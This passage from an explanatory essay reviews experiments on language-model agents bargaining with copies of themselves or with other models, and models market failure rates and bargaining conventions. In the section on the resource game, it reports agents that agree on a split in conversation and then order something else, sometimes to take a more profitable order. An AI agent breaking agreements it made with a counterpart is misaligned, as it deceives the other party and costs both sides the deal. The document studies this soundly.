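He found that the models' average claims ranged from 32 to 51 per cent when they played each other, so any two averages add up to between 64 and 102. The total exceeds 100 only when both models are near the top of the range, and the riskiest pairing is the highest-claiming model with itself. A market made up of these models might see few clashes however many vendors it had, because nearly all of them make modest claims, but some money would go unclaimed.

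However, averages are a poor guide to how often claims clash, because a difference of a few points around one half can decide whether two claims are compatible. Affonso reports averages but not clash rates for same-model or mixed pairs. Suppose a model claims 50 four times in five and 55 the rest of the time, for an average of 51. If two copies claim independently, they fail whenever either asks for 55, which happens 36 per cent of the time. Another model could reach the same average by claiming 45 half the time and 57 the other half, and two copies of it would fail three times out of four.

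These figures call for caution for other reasons too. Only 16 of the 25 models were paired with other models, and most of those were small, cheap versions. The more capable models played only against fixed strategies, such as a program that always makes the same kind of claim, and they played each game once against each strategy. Most games also ran for ten rounds with the full history visible, which gives an agent time to lower a claim that has just failed, an opportunity that a real contract may not offer.

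Models from the same vendor can also differ. Besides the shifts between generations, Affonso found a gap of about 30 points between the cooperation rates of Anthropic's cheap Haiku models and its larger ones. Cooperation didn't predict claims, so this gap doesn't show that their claims differ as much.

### The same three models in both kinds of pair

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, ran the comparison that the other experiments leave out. Two agents share fixed supplies of resources such as wood, stone and gold. Each agent has a budget and a private list of projects, such as one that turns three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. The agents can send up to five messages each, then they submit their orders at the same time. If their combined orders for any resource exceed the supply, both get nothing for that round.

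This is a Nash demand game in which the agents talk before dividing several goods. Yao and colleagues call a void round an overdraw. Every scenario has an outcome with a positive joint payoff, so the overdraw rate is a disagreement rate.

They also controlled how far the agents' interests conflicted. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the most that each agent could earn if it had the whole pool to itself, and let $M$ be the most they can earn together. The ratio

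$$\frac{M}{V_1 + V_2}$$

is 1 when both agents can carry out their best plans at once. The scenarios set $V_1$ equal to $V_2$, so at a ratio of 0.5 the two together can earn only what one of them could earn alone. If each could make 100 points with the pool to itself, the pair can make 200 points at a ratio of 1, 160 at 0.8 and 100 at 0.5. At the lowest ratio, somebody usually has to give up a lot, and the researchers built the scenarios so that the best joint outcome could favour either agent.

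The three models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which make three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 40 four-round games at each level of conflict, so each figure in the table comes from about 160 rounds. The researchers used only scenarios that every model could solve alone when it had all the information, so the failures don't come from arithmetic that one of the models couldn't do.

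| Rounds that ended in an overdraw | Strong conflict (0.5) | Some conflict (0.8) | No conflict (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini with itself | 22.7% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 30.0% | 14.4% | 6.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 with itself | 38.8% | 32.5% | 16.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 Mini | 10.6% (26) | 5.0% (12) | 1.3% (5) |
| GPT-5 Mini with Qwen 3.5 | 16.9% (31) | 13.8% (21) | 6.3% (10) |
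| Qwen 3.5 with Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% (34) | 16.9% (23) | 7.5% (11) |

*In brackets: the rate halfway between the two models' rates with their own copies.*

Mixed pairs clashed less than same-model pairs at every level of conflict. Under strong conflict, the same-model pairs failed 30.5 per cent of the time on average and the mixed pairs 19.0 per cent. Under some conflict the figures were 18.8 and 11.9 per cent, and with no conflict 8.8 and 5.0 per cent. Each model fills two of the six seats in each group, so the overall comparison isn't distorted by one group having better models.

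The numbers in brackets are for checking whether competence alone could explain this. If each model had a fixed chance of spoiling a round, whatever its partner, a mixed pair would fail about as often as the average of the two same-model pairs, or very slightly more often. All nine mixed pairs failed less often than that average. Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini together failed less than half as often as two copies of GPT-5 Mini. A more reliable partner can't explain this, because GPT-5 Mini was the most reliable model in same-model play.

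The advantage is smaller for a firm deciding whether to avoid its own model. A firm that uses GPT-5 Mini does better against Sonnet than against another GPT-5 Mini at every level of conflict. It does better against Qwen only under strong conflict, and at other levels another GPT-5 Mini is the safer counterpart. Yao and colleagues similarly conclude, from how much of the possible reward the pairs earned, that as conflict eases, the ability of each model matters more than the variety in the pair.

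Mixed pairs also weren't better at finding the best joint plan. Under strong conflict they reached it in 29 per cent of rounds on average, compared with 33 per cent for same-model pairs. Mixed pairs earned more because they had fewer rounds with zero payoff.

### What the copies had in common

Yao and colleagues suggest that differences in behaviour help agents coordinate when their goals conflict. Their experiment is consistent with this but didn't test it separately. The suggestion also fits what the derivation of when likeness helps would predict for two agents that share a habit of pressing their claims. Under strong conflict, only one agent can pursue its best plan and the rules don't determine which one. Two copies of one model are more likely than two different models to press their claims at the same time.

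The differences may partly reflect how readily each model gives way. When the other agent explicitly proposed what it should take, Sonnet went along 44 per cent of the time, Qwen 32 per cent and GPT-5 Mini 21 per cent. Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini, the most and least compliant models, had the fewest overdraws of any pair, perhaps because a bold agent met a modest one. But the other two pairs had similar gaps in compliance, 11 points for GPT-5 Mini and Qwen and 12 points for Qwen and Sonnet, and quite different results. Under strong conflict, the first pair's overdraw rate was 14 points below its halfway mark, while the second's was only 5 points below. Three pairs are too few to tell whether compliance is related to overdraws.

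Many of the clashes came from broken agreements rather than different ideas of a fair division. According to a language model that Yao and colleagues used as a judge, in 41.7 per cent of the overdrawn rounds the agents settled on a split in conversation and then at least one of them ordered something else. In some cases the agent that had proposed the split made a new plan without referring to its own proposal. In others it noticed a more profitable order and broke the agreement. The judge's labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers, so the exact share is uncertain, but an agent that loses track of its promises will cause overdraws however well it understands the other side's idea of fairness.

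Hidden information explains some of the remaining clashes. The researchers repeated the experiment for the pair of GPT-5 Mini and Qwen with both agents' projects visible from the start. Overdraws fell from 12.3 to 8.1 per cent, but broken agreements hardly changed, going from 14.8 to 13.8 per cent of rounds. Nobody ran this version with same-model pairs, so it is unclear whether copies would have gained more.

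Conversation had a much larger effect than the choice of partner. Yao and colleagues also had the same-model pairs play without messages. When the pairs could talk, the share of rounds in which they overdrew fell from 78.2 to 30.5 per cent under strong conflict, from 67.0 to 18.8 per cent under some conflict, and from 38.5 to 8.8 per cent with none. Two copies that can't talk are evidently very poor at guessing each other's orders, even when a plan exists that satisfies both in full. Most of the benefit that Hubinger expected from shared design should have been visible here, where the agents had only their similarity to rely on.

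This baseline had no mixed pairs, though, so two different models might have overdrawn more or less than 78 per cent of the time without messages. It was also small, with four games for each combination of model, conflict level and type of partner. Testing mixed pairs without messages would show whether their advantage comes from the amounts they claim or from how they talk. Two agents with different habits might claim compatible amounts straight away, or they might begin further apart and use the conversation better, for instance because one makes proposals and the other accepts them.

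### How much weight can the comparison bear?

The result is less firm than the number of rounds suggests, because the four rounds of a game aren't independent. The agents usually remember earlier rounds and often face the same scenario again. In games with an unchanged scenario, pairs repeated the same orders in 46.5 per cent of rounds. After an overdraw, they almost always changed at least one order, and they earned points in 83.3 per cent of the rounds that followed.

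The strength of this evidence depends on how independent the rounds within a game are. Under strong conflict, the gap between GPT-5 Mini paired with itself and GPT-5 Mini paired with Sonnet is 12 points. If all 160 rounds in each cell were independent, the standard error of that gap would be roughly 4 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. If the four rounds of each game amounted to a single observation, the standard error would be roughly 8 points, and the gap could easily be luck. The true standard error is somewhere in between. When the three pairs of each kind are pooled, the gap between same-model and mixed pairs is 11.5 points, about twice its standard error even if each game counts as one observation.

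The experiment also used only three models, a weakness that more games wouldn't fix. One of the three mixed pairs, Qwen with Sonnet, did barely better than Sonnet with itself under strong conflict (29.4 against 30.0 per cent), and a different trio might contain two models that clash badly. Yao and colleagues note that they didn't test flagship models or pairs of people, gave the agents equal power, and fixed the length of the conversation. The agents weren't negotiating for clients with opposing instructions either, so the experiment provides little evidence about the slant towards one's own side that appeared in the lawsuit studies.

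### Bargaining that runs until someone accepts

In the experiments so far, a pair of incompatible claims ends the round. Most commercial negotiations give the parties more chances to agree, and deals rarely fail when they do. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knows how strong demand is bargains with a seller who doesn't, and they take turns proposing a quantity and a payment. Some negotiations paired a model with itself, some paired the vendors' flagships with each other, and some paired a stronger model with a weaker one from the same vendor.

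The agents reached a deal in 98.9 per cent of negotiations, which would leave roughly 110 failures in the whole experiment. With so few failures, the choice of partner can't have had much effect on average on whether the agents reached a deal, unless nearly all the failures fell in a few small groups. Disagreement mainly caused delay. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the theoretical benchmark of fully rational players, and each round of delay reduced the value of the deal. Depending on how impatient the parties were, they lost between 21 and 34 per cent of the surplus that an ideal deal would have created.

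A high rate of agreement can come from agents accepting bad deals. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the flagship models.

Copies might still have an advantage in a game where both sides must claim their shares at the same time. When a vendor's models played both sides of a contract negotiation, the buyer got an average of 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. If agents had to submit those shares as simultaneous claims, two agents from the same vendor would reach a deal. But an Alibaba buyer would claim 70 per cent and an OpenAI seller 60, so their deal would fail, just as the parts contract does when the two agents follow different norms. In the actual experiment the agents had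 several rounds to adjust, so their different expectations mostly affected who got the better deal. Reversing which vendor's flagship sold and which bought moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Alibaba's flagship kept only 27 per cent of the surplus when it sold to the other vendors' flagships, which is about the 30 per cent a seller would get if it was used to buyers taking 70.

An earlier study of vendors' models, *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), ran more than 80,000 games between 13 language models. In one type of game, two owners of a company take turns proposing how to split the proceeds of its sale. The money loses value with every round of delay, and both get nothing if they never agree. The study varied whether the players could send messages, whether each knew how much the other lost from delay, and how long the game could last. No single model did best on any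 measure, and here too a model's results depended strongly on which model it faced. The study's efficiency measure adds up what the two players receive after the loss from delay and counts a failed deal as zero, so late agreements and failed deals both lower it. This is a sensible measure of lost value, but a low score may come from slow agents that always settle.

### Why copies help in one experiment and hurt in another

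The experiments gave their agents different means of avoiding a clash.

| Experiment | Can agents exchange messages? | Can they revise a claim? | What tells the sides apart? | Outcome for copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballestero and colleagues, matching | no | no | nothing, and nothing has to | better than different models |
| Ballestero and colleagues, differing | no | no | nothing | worse than different models |
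| Yao and colleagues | yes | only in the next round | private projects, but no roles | worse than different models |
| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | yes | yes, until a deal or the end | one buys and one sells | nearly all pairs of any kind reach a deal |

Whether agents have distinct roles probably matters most. Neither Yao and colleagues' game nor the differing task had roles, so two copies had little basis for deciding which should give way. Buyer and seller roles provide one, and the shares of 40, 50 and 70 per cent suggest that models from different vendors differ in what they treat as usual for a buyer. None of these experiments had agents in fixed roles make simultaneous, final claims in both same-model and mixed pairs, which is where copies would have the best chance of clashing less than different models.

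Similarity between agents matters less, whether it helps or hurts, when they can exchange messages or negotiate over several rounds. They can ask what the other side wants instead of guessing from their own habits, and they can recover from a bad first offer by making another. This probably explains why deals were so common in the supply-chain study, although those agents also knew the payoff formulas in advance. Agents that exchange messages can still clash if they make their final claims simultaneously, as the broken agreements in the resource game show.

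Private information makes it harder for any two agents to find compatible claims. A copy may know how its counterpart would reason from the facts, but this helps only if their conversation reveals those facts.

Copies of one model are clearly better than different models at converging on the same answer, and clearly worse at choosing different ones. This doesn't establish that copies will rarely make incompatible demands, and in the only direct comparison here, mixed pairs failed about two thirds as often as same-model pairs under strong conflict. That comparison used three models in a game without roles, so it is weak evidence about contracts between buyers and sellers. It is stronger evidence against the general form of Hubinger's argument, which makes no exception for bargains where the two sides can rely only on their similarity.

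## How does the mix of models in a market change how often deals fail?

The overall disagreement rate in a market depends on how often each pair of models fails to reach a deal, and on how often that pair meets. Suppose that model $i$ runs a share $w_i$ of all the agents, and that agents meet at random. In a large market, the first agent in an encounter runs on model $i$ with probability $w_i$ and the second runs on model $j$ with probability $w_j$. If $D_{ij}$ is the disagreement rate when those two models bargain, the rate for the whole market is

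$$R = \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j D_{ij}.$$

With only two models, whose shares are $w$ and $1-w$, this becomes

$$R = w^2 D_{11} + (1-w)^2 D_{22} + 2w(1-w) D_{12}.$$

The mixed pair counts twice because either agent can be the one that runs on model 1.

### When does diversity raise the rate?

The sum is much simpler if every same-model pair fails at one rate, $D_{\text{same}}$, and every mixed pair fails at another, $D_{\text{mixed}}$. Then all that matters is the probability that two random agents share a model. This probability is the concentration index $H = \sum_i w_i^2$, which is 1 for a single model, 1/2 for two equally common models and 1/3 for three. So

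$$R = H D_{\text{same}} + (1-H) D_{\text{mixed}} = D_{\text{mixed}} + H\,(D_{\text{same}} - D_{\text{mixed}}).$$

As a market spreads over more models, $H$ falls. This raises $R$ if mixed pairs fail more often than same-model pairs, and lowers it if they fail less often.

The supply-chain negotiations suggest how mixed pairs could fail more often. The usual split gives the buyer 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 with Google's and 70 with Alibaba's. If agents again had to make final, simultaneous claims based on their vendor's usual split, two agents from the same vendor would always reach a deal. An Alibaba buyer and an OpenAI seller would claim 70 and 60 per cent and fail, but an OpenAI buyer and an Alibaba seller would claim 40 and 30 and succeed. Every mixed pair would fail in exactly one of the two ways of assigning buyer and seller, so $D_{\text{same}} = 0$, $D_{\text{mixed}} = 1/2$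 and $R = (1-H)/2$. A monoculture would lose no deals, while a market divided equally among the three vendors would lose a third.

In Yao, Zou and Hawkins's resource game, by contrast, 30.5 per cent of same-model pairs and 19.0 per cent of mixed pairs failed to reach a deal under strong conflict, so a more diverse mix of models lowers the failure rate.

Shapira and colleagues found no difference in efficiency between pairs running the same model and mixed pairs across their games of bargaining, price negotiation and persuasion. If failure rates followed the same pattern, $R$ wouldn't depend on $H$. But their efficiency measure for bargaining also penalises late agreements, and the 13 models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

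### A worked example with three models

The simplified formula hides large differences between models. The table below shows the full sum, calculated with the overdraw rates that Yao and colleagues measured under strong conflict.

| Market | $H$ | Rounds that fail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini only | 1 | 22.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 only | 1 | 30.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 only | 1 | 38.8% |
| Half GPT-5 Mini, half Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 18.5% |
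| Half GPT-5 Mini, half Qwen 3.5 | 0.50 | 23.8% |
| Half Sonnet 4.5, half Qwen 3.5 | 0.50 | 31.9% |
| 62% GPT-5 Mini, 38% Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 18.1% |
| One third each | 0.33 | 22.8% |

*The mixes are arithmetic, not measurements. They assume random meetings and use rates from about 160 rounds per pair.*

The failure rate depends more on which models are present than on how many there are. The three half-and-half markets have the same $H$, but their failure rates differ by up to 13 percentage points. Deals fail at least as often in the most diverse market, with a third of its agents on each model, as in a market that uses only GPT-5 Mini. They fail more often in a market of Sonnet and Qwen than in one with Sonnet alone. Deals between Sonnet and Qwen fail slightly less often than deals between two copies of Sonnet, but the mixed market also includes deals between two copies of Qwen, which fail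 more often.

The averaged rates would also have been misleading for the 62/38 market, where $H$ is 0.53. Using them gives a predicted failure rate of 25 per cent of rounds, while the full sum gives 18 per cent.

A new model with a small share of the market lowers the failure rate $R$ only if its deals with the existing agents fail less often than their deals among themselves. If the new model takes a share $\varepsilon$ and all the other shares shrink in proportion, $R$ changes by about $2\varepsilon(f - R)$, where $f$ is the fraction of its encounters with the existing agents that fail. In the 62/38 market, a Qwen agent would fail in about 22 per cent of these encounters, compared with 18 per cent among the existing agents, so adding Qwen would raise the failure rate even though it would make the market more diverse.

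Diversity helps even less in this example when interests conflict less. A market split equally among three models fails in 14.2 per cent of rounds under some conflict and 6.3 per cent under none, compared with 9.4 and 3.8 per cent for GPT-5 Mini alone. An even mix of GPT-5 Mini and Sonnet still fails less often than either, at about 8.5 and 3.2 per cent.

The samples are too small to support precise conclusions. The 62/38 market's advantage over GPT-5 Mini alone is 4.6 points, or between one and two standard errors, depending on how independent the rounds within a game are. The 62/38 split also minimises the formula for these particular numbers, so some of its advantage is probably luck.

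### When agents don't meet at random

Real markets have patterns of trade. To allow for them, we can replace $w_i w_j$ with $m_{ij}$, the share of all encounters in which an agent on model $i$ bargains with one on model $j$:

$$R = \sum_i \sum_j m_{ij} D_{ij}.$$

Some trade may take place on platforms where every agent runs on the host's model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* mentions a small example, Anthropic's Project Deal, in which employees' Claude agents traded personal belongings with one another. If a fraction $a$ of all encounters happens on such platforms and the rest are random, the probability that two agents share a model rises from $H$ to $a + (1-a)H$. In the market with equal thirds, moving half the encounters onto three equally busy platforms of this kind raises the failure rate from 22.8 to 26.7 per cent, although the models' shares don't change.

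The mix of models may also differ between buyers and sellers. If $b_i$ is model $i$'s share among buyers and $s_i$ its share among sellers, a buyer and a seller share a model with probability $\sum_i b_i s_i$. Suppose all buyers use GPT-5 Mini and all sellers use Sonnet. Each side is a monoculture, but no agent meets a copy of itself. The failure rate would be 10.6 per cent, lower than with any random mix of the two models.

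Who uses which model can matter even more. In the thought experiment with final claims, no deal would fail if all buyers used OpenAI's models and all sellers used Alibaba's, but every deal would fail if the two sides swapped vendors. Model shares are the same in both markets, and $H$ is 1/2 in each.

Model shares are an even worse guide to $R$ when a few large firms do much of the trading. If 40 per cent of all encounters are between the same two firms, their choice of models affects $R$ more than the choices of thousands of small firms. Such firms also become familiar with each other, which can change the failure rate for a pair of models. Yao and colleagues compared games in which both agents remembered earlier rounds with games in which one agent's memory was wiped before each round. Under strong conflict, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen overdrew in 11.2 per cent of rounds when both remembered and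 22.5 per cent when one agent's memory was wiped. For two copies of Qwen the figures were 30 and 48 per cent, but for two copies of Sonnet wiping one agent's memory made no difference.

### Which model would a firm choose?

The mix is not fixed, because firms choose their models and may react to what other firms use. Suppose they care only about avoiding failed deals. In a market that uses only GPT-5 Mini, a firm can cut its failure rate from 22.7 to 10.6 per cent by switching to Sonnet. As more firms switch, Sonnet agents meet one another more often and the advantage shrinks. It disappears when about 62 per cent of agents use GPT-5 Mini, because agents on either model then fail 18 per cent of the time. This mix has the lowest $R$. Firms reach it without coordinating because a failed deal harms both sides, so a switch that reduces one firm's failures also reduces its counterparts'.

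Firms also want a large share of the surplus, however, and here one firm's gain is another's loss. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* gives enough figures to work out how the vendors' flagship models divided the surplus in every combination:

| Buyer's model | Seller uses GPT-5.2 | Seller uses Gemini 3 Pro | Seller uses Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
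| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

*Buyer's share of the surplus. The figure for Qwen3-Max buying from GPT-5.2 comes from the reported difference between the two directions of that pairing.*

A firm that buys as often as it sells and uses one model for both roles would do best with Gemini, whether it faces GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max or Gemini itself. Averaged over the two roles, Gemini gets 56 per cent of the surplus against GPT-5.2 and 59 per cent against Qwen3-Max. It tended to open by claiming 82 to 92 per cent of the surplus, while GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and Qwen3-Max, when selling, mostly added a margin to its costs. Every such firm would therefore adopt Gemini, and the advantage would disappear because two Gemini agents get 50 per cent each on average.

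A firm that can use one model for buying and another for selling would choose differently. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gets the largest share as a buyer against all three sellers, even though it is the weakest seller. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 does best as a seller against it, keeping 41 per cent to Gemini's 39, but that difference is too small to rely on. If buyers and sellers both chose this way, every negotiation would have an Alibaba buyer and an OpenAI seller, the pairing that fails every time in the thought experiment with final claims.

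These choices didn't raise the disagreement rate in the study. All 1,440 negotiations between different vendors' flagships ended in a deal, because the agents had up to ten rounds to adjust. But a firm that chose its model based on results like these and then used it where agents can't revise their claims could see many more deals fail.

### A two-by-two example

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even when firms take failed deals into account. Suppose there are two models, a bold one and a modest one, and the surplus is 100. Two modest agents fail 5 per cent of the time and otherwise split the surplus evenly. A bold agent and a modest agent fail 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise the bold one gets 60. Two bold agents fail 25 per cent of the time and otherwise split evenly. A firm's average earnings are then:

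| Firm's model | Counterpart is modest | Counterpart is bold |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 47.5 | 36 |
| Bold | 54 | 37.5 |

The bold model earns more whatever the counterpart uses, so every firm chooses it. The market's failure rate then rises from 5 to 25 per cent, and each firm's earnings fall from 47.5 to 37.5. No firm gains by returning to the modest model alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had both chosen otherwise. Concentration, $H$, is 1 both before and after the switch, so measuring it alone would not reveal the change.

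Now suppose that two bold agents fail half the time, so they earn only 25 each. A firm that expects a bold counterpart now does better with the modest model, which earns 36. The market settles where the two models earn the same, with about 37 per cent of agents using the bold model. The overall failure rate is then about 13.5 per cent, and each firm earns about 43. Deals between two bold agents fail more often than before, but fewer deals fail overall because fewer firms use the bold model.

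Shapira and colleagues used their data to analyse a similar game, in which two users each choose a model to represent them, knowing the type of game but not its details. They looked for stable pairs of models. In bargaining, the only stable pair without randomising had Claude 3.5 Sonnet making the first offer and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the other role. Price negotiation had two stable pairs and persuasion had one, and in every case the two sides used different models. The best choice also depended on the opponent's model. When the second player used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first player did best with Mistral Large, which otherwise ranked eleventh of the 13 models in that role.

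Finding the best model is harder for a real firm, which usually sees only its own results. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten open-weight models and five games. Software picked a model for each round and adjusted its choices based on the results, without knowing which model the opponent used. The most successful method tried the models and moved towards those that had done well, but it still did worse than using the best single model throughout. In a separate analysis, the number of detectable differences between models levelled off only after about 150 repetitions. A firm that negotiates a few dozen contracts a year could easily settle on the wrong model.

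### How concentrated are today's agents?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families.

We can't calculate $H$ for negotiating agents from this figure, because it counts products rather than the share of bargains that each model takes part in. One popular product may handle more bargains than the other 29 combined. Staufer and colleagues also included only general-purpose agents, which leaves out specialised negotiators such as those from Pactum, which Walmart uses for small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

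The finding suggests a rough range for the failure rate. If the three families handled every bargain, $H$ at the level of families would be lowest, at 1/3, with equal shares. It would be 0.38 with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and 0.66 with shares of 80, 10 and 10. With the average overdraw rates under strong conflict, these three values of $H$ imply failure rates of about 23, 23 and 27 per cent, and a full monoculture implies about 31. The range from 23 to 31 per cent is about half as wide as the gap between the best and worst single-model markets.

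Measuring concentration by family also overstates how often copies meet, since each family contains several base models. If every family were divided equally between two models, $H$ would be halved. Models in one family can behave very differently. Mammadli and colleagues had IBM's Granite 4.1 models play single rounds of chicken, in which neither player saw the other's move and a clash meant that both dared. The 8B version dared in 96 per cent of rounds, while the smaller 3B and the larger 30B versions never did. Two 8B agents would therefore clash about 92 per cent of the time, and two 3B agents never would. A market divided equally among the three sizes would see clashes in about 10 per cent of encounters, but a survey that counted all three as "Granite" could not distinguish it from a market of only 8B or only 3B agents.

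Outsiders will find it hard to collect better figures. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents don't disclose by default that they are AI, let alone which model they run on.

### How much do prompts and fine-tuning dilute a shared model?

Firms can also change a model's bargaining habits with their own instructions. If a fraction $p$ of the firms on each model leave its habits alone and the rest change them in different ways, only $p^2$ of the same-model pairs consist of two agents with the original habits. If 70 per cent of firms leave the habits alone, this is 49 per cent, so for predicting clashes the market behaves roughly as if $H$ were half its measured value.

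A single instruction can matter as much as the choice of partner. Yao and colleagues told Qwen and Sonnet to start each conversation by sharing their project details. In 20 games under strong conflict, overdraws fell from 28.7 to 17.5 per cent of rounds, a drop about as large as the average gap between same-model and mixed pairs. Another instruction, to reason about the other side's goals, made the pair less likely to find the best joint plan. Both agents got the same instruction, which rival firms wouldn't normally arrange.

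Both agents in the supply-chain study were told how much each side loses from delay, and these figures affected the division of the surplus more than the vendor did. In negotiations between different vendors' flagships, buyers got 81 per cent of the surplus when the seller was the impatient side and 46 per cent when the buyer was. Swapping the vendors' roles changed the division by only 7 to 18 points. Patience accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in the division, but that calculation covered only negotiations between copies of the same model, left out the vendor as a factor, and explained about 15 per cent of the total variation.

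Alibaba's models also still favoured buyers most, and OpenAI's least, when the researchers removed free conversation or took the cost of delay out of the prompts. Instructions may therefore change every model's behaviour without removing the differences between vendors. None of these experiments fine-tuned a negotiator, so they don't show how much more that would change.

Firms have a reason to prompt their agents to be tougher. When delay was moderately costly to the seller, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if the researchers told them they were more patient than their client really was. Buyers' results varied more by model. The study kept the other side's instructions fixed, so it doesn't show what happens when both firms exaggerate their patience. Those firms could end up like the two that both chose the bold model, even if neither had switched vendors.

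## What bargaining conventions form when AI agents keep meeting?

The disagreement rate between two models stays fixed only if their agents keep bargaining in the same way. Agents that remember past deals can adjust their demands, and after enough encounters a whole market may settle on one division that all the agents expect and therefore demand. Such a bargaining convention could coordinate demands as a shared norm would, even among agents that started with different ideas of what is fair.

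Human markets have many conventions of this kind. *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts* (Young and Burke, 2000), a case study of farming in Illinois, describes customary contracts, whose terms are standard in one place for one purpose. Once established, these terms tend to last because they shape what people consider fair in that type of bargain.

### How a convention forms and breaks

The economist H. Peyton Young modelled the process in *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993). Applied to the parts contract, his model works like this:

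1. There is a population of manufacturers and a separate population of suppliers. In each period, one manufacturer meets one supplier and they play the Nash demand game.
2. Before claiming, each looks at a random sample of recent bargains and notes what the other side claimed.
3. Each makes the claim that would have earned the most on average against that sample.
4. Occasionally an agent makes an arbitrary claim instead, by mistake or as an experiment.
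5. The new claims enter the record and the oldest ones drop out.

If every recent manufacturer claimed 75 and every recent supplier claimed 25, both sides will do the same again. Any exact division of the 100 would last forever once all the claims on record matched it, provided no one made mistakes, but when agents do make mistakes, some divisions last much longer than others.

Suppose the convention gives an agent $x$, and a fraction $f$ of its sample consists of counterparts who claimed $\delta$ too much. If the agent keeps claiming $x$, it earns $(1-f)x$ on average. If it lowers its claim to $x-\delta$, it always gets a deal. It therefore gives way when

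$$f > \frac{\delta}{x}.$$

An agent with a large share backs down sooner because it loses more when a deal fails. The table shows how many 5-point overclaims an agent has to see before it backs down.

| Convention (manufacturer, supplier) | Manufacturer gives way at | Supplier gives way at |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 10% of its sample | 10% of its sample |
| 60, 40 | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| 75, 25 | 6.7% | 20% |
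| 90, 10 | 5.6% | 50% |

A convention breaks when either side gives way, so the smaller number in each row is how many mistakes it takes to break that convention. This number is highest for the even split. When mistakes are rare, a cluster of them is far rarer, so the market spends nearly all its time in the convention that takes the most mistakes to break. If both sides look at equally many records and care only about average earnings, that convention is 50 each.

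The outcome changes if one side sees more records. Suppose manufacturers sample 60 bargains and suppliers only 20. At an even split, two overclaims are enough to bring a supplier to the point of giving way, while a manufacturer needs to see six. At 75 to 25, both need to see four, and this is now the hardest convention to dislodge. In general, with sample sizes $s_M$ and $s_S$ and small steps between possible claims, the long-run convention gives manufacturers the $x$ that maximises

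$$x^{s_M}(100-x)^{s_S}.$$

This is the Nash function with extra weight for the better-informed side. If agents on the same side have different sample sizes, the smallest one determines that side's weight, because the agents with the smallest samples give way first.

The model predicts an even split again if agents can switch roles. When the same agents sometimes buy and sometimes sell, and the least informed are among them, the smallest sample is found on both sides and neither has an advantage. If roles stay separate, the model predicts a weighted division. A large buyer whose agent can search thousands of old contracts would then do well against small suppliers with a handful each, even if all of them used the same base model.

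These results hold under some changes to the model but not others. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, find that equally informed agents still end up at the Nash solution when some of them can anticipate the others' replies. But under logit choice, where agents make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff, *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* derives a different long-run division, which also depends on the best payoff each side could get. A language model's odd claims are probably not uniformly random either, so Young's exact formula may not hold for it.

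### When agents can see which group the other belongs to

Long-run results can be misleading, because a market may take an extremely long time to reach them. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) simulated a simpler version in which agents could claim only 30, 50 or 70 per cent. All agents came from one population, and each remembered the claims of its own recent opponents.

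A claim of 30 always succeeds in this game. A claim of 50 earns more on average if fewer than 40 per cent of opponents claim 70. But if an agent has never met anyone who claimed 50, claiming 50 is never its best choice, because claiming 70 earns more against opponents who claim 30, and claiming 30 earns more against those who claim 70.

Two patterns can therefore sustain themselves. In one, everyone expects 50 and claims 50. In the other, which Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state, agents switch between 30 and 70 without settling on 50. Sometimes both claim 70 and the deal fails, and sometimes both claim 30 and leave part of the total unclaimed. When the two claims earn the same on average, four in seven claims are for 70, so about a third of deals fail.

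Agents eventually settle on equal division, but one fractious state lasted more than a billion periods. The time needed to reach equal division grows exponentially with the number of agents and the length of their memory. With just ten agents that each remembered 13 encounters, it averaged more than 100,000 periods. A longer memory can therefore delay equal division, because agents also remember old conflicts for longer.

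The researchers then gave each agent a visible tag, dark or light, that had no bearing on its abilities or its claim to the money. Agents kept separate memories of dark and light opponents. With 50 agents of each kind, different random starting points led to very different societies:

- In one run, nearly everyone divided equally.
- In another, dark and light agents divided equally with each other, and so did dark agents among themselves, but light agents quarrelled with other light agents.
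- In a third, agents divided equally within their own group, but dark agents got 70 and light agents 30 whenever the two met.
- In a fourth, dark agents got the larger share from light agents and divided equally among themselves, while light agents kept quarrelling with one another.

The unequal states were so stable that Axtell and colleagues couldn't systematically measure how long they lasted, although equal division is still the long-run prediction.

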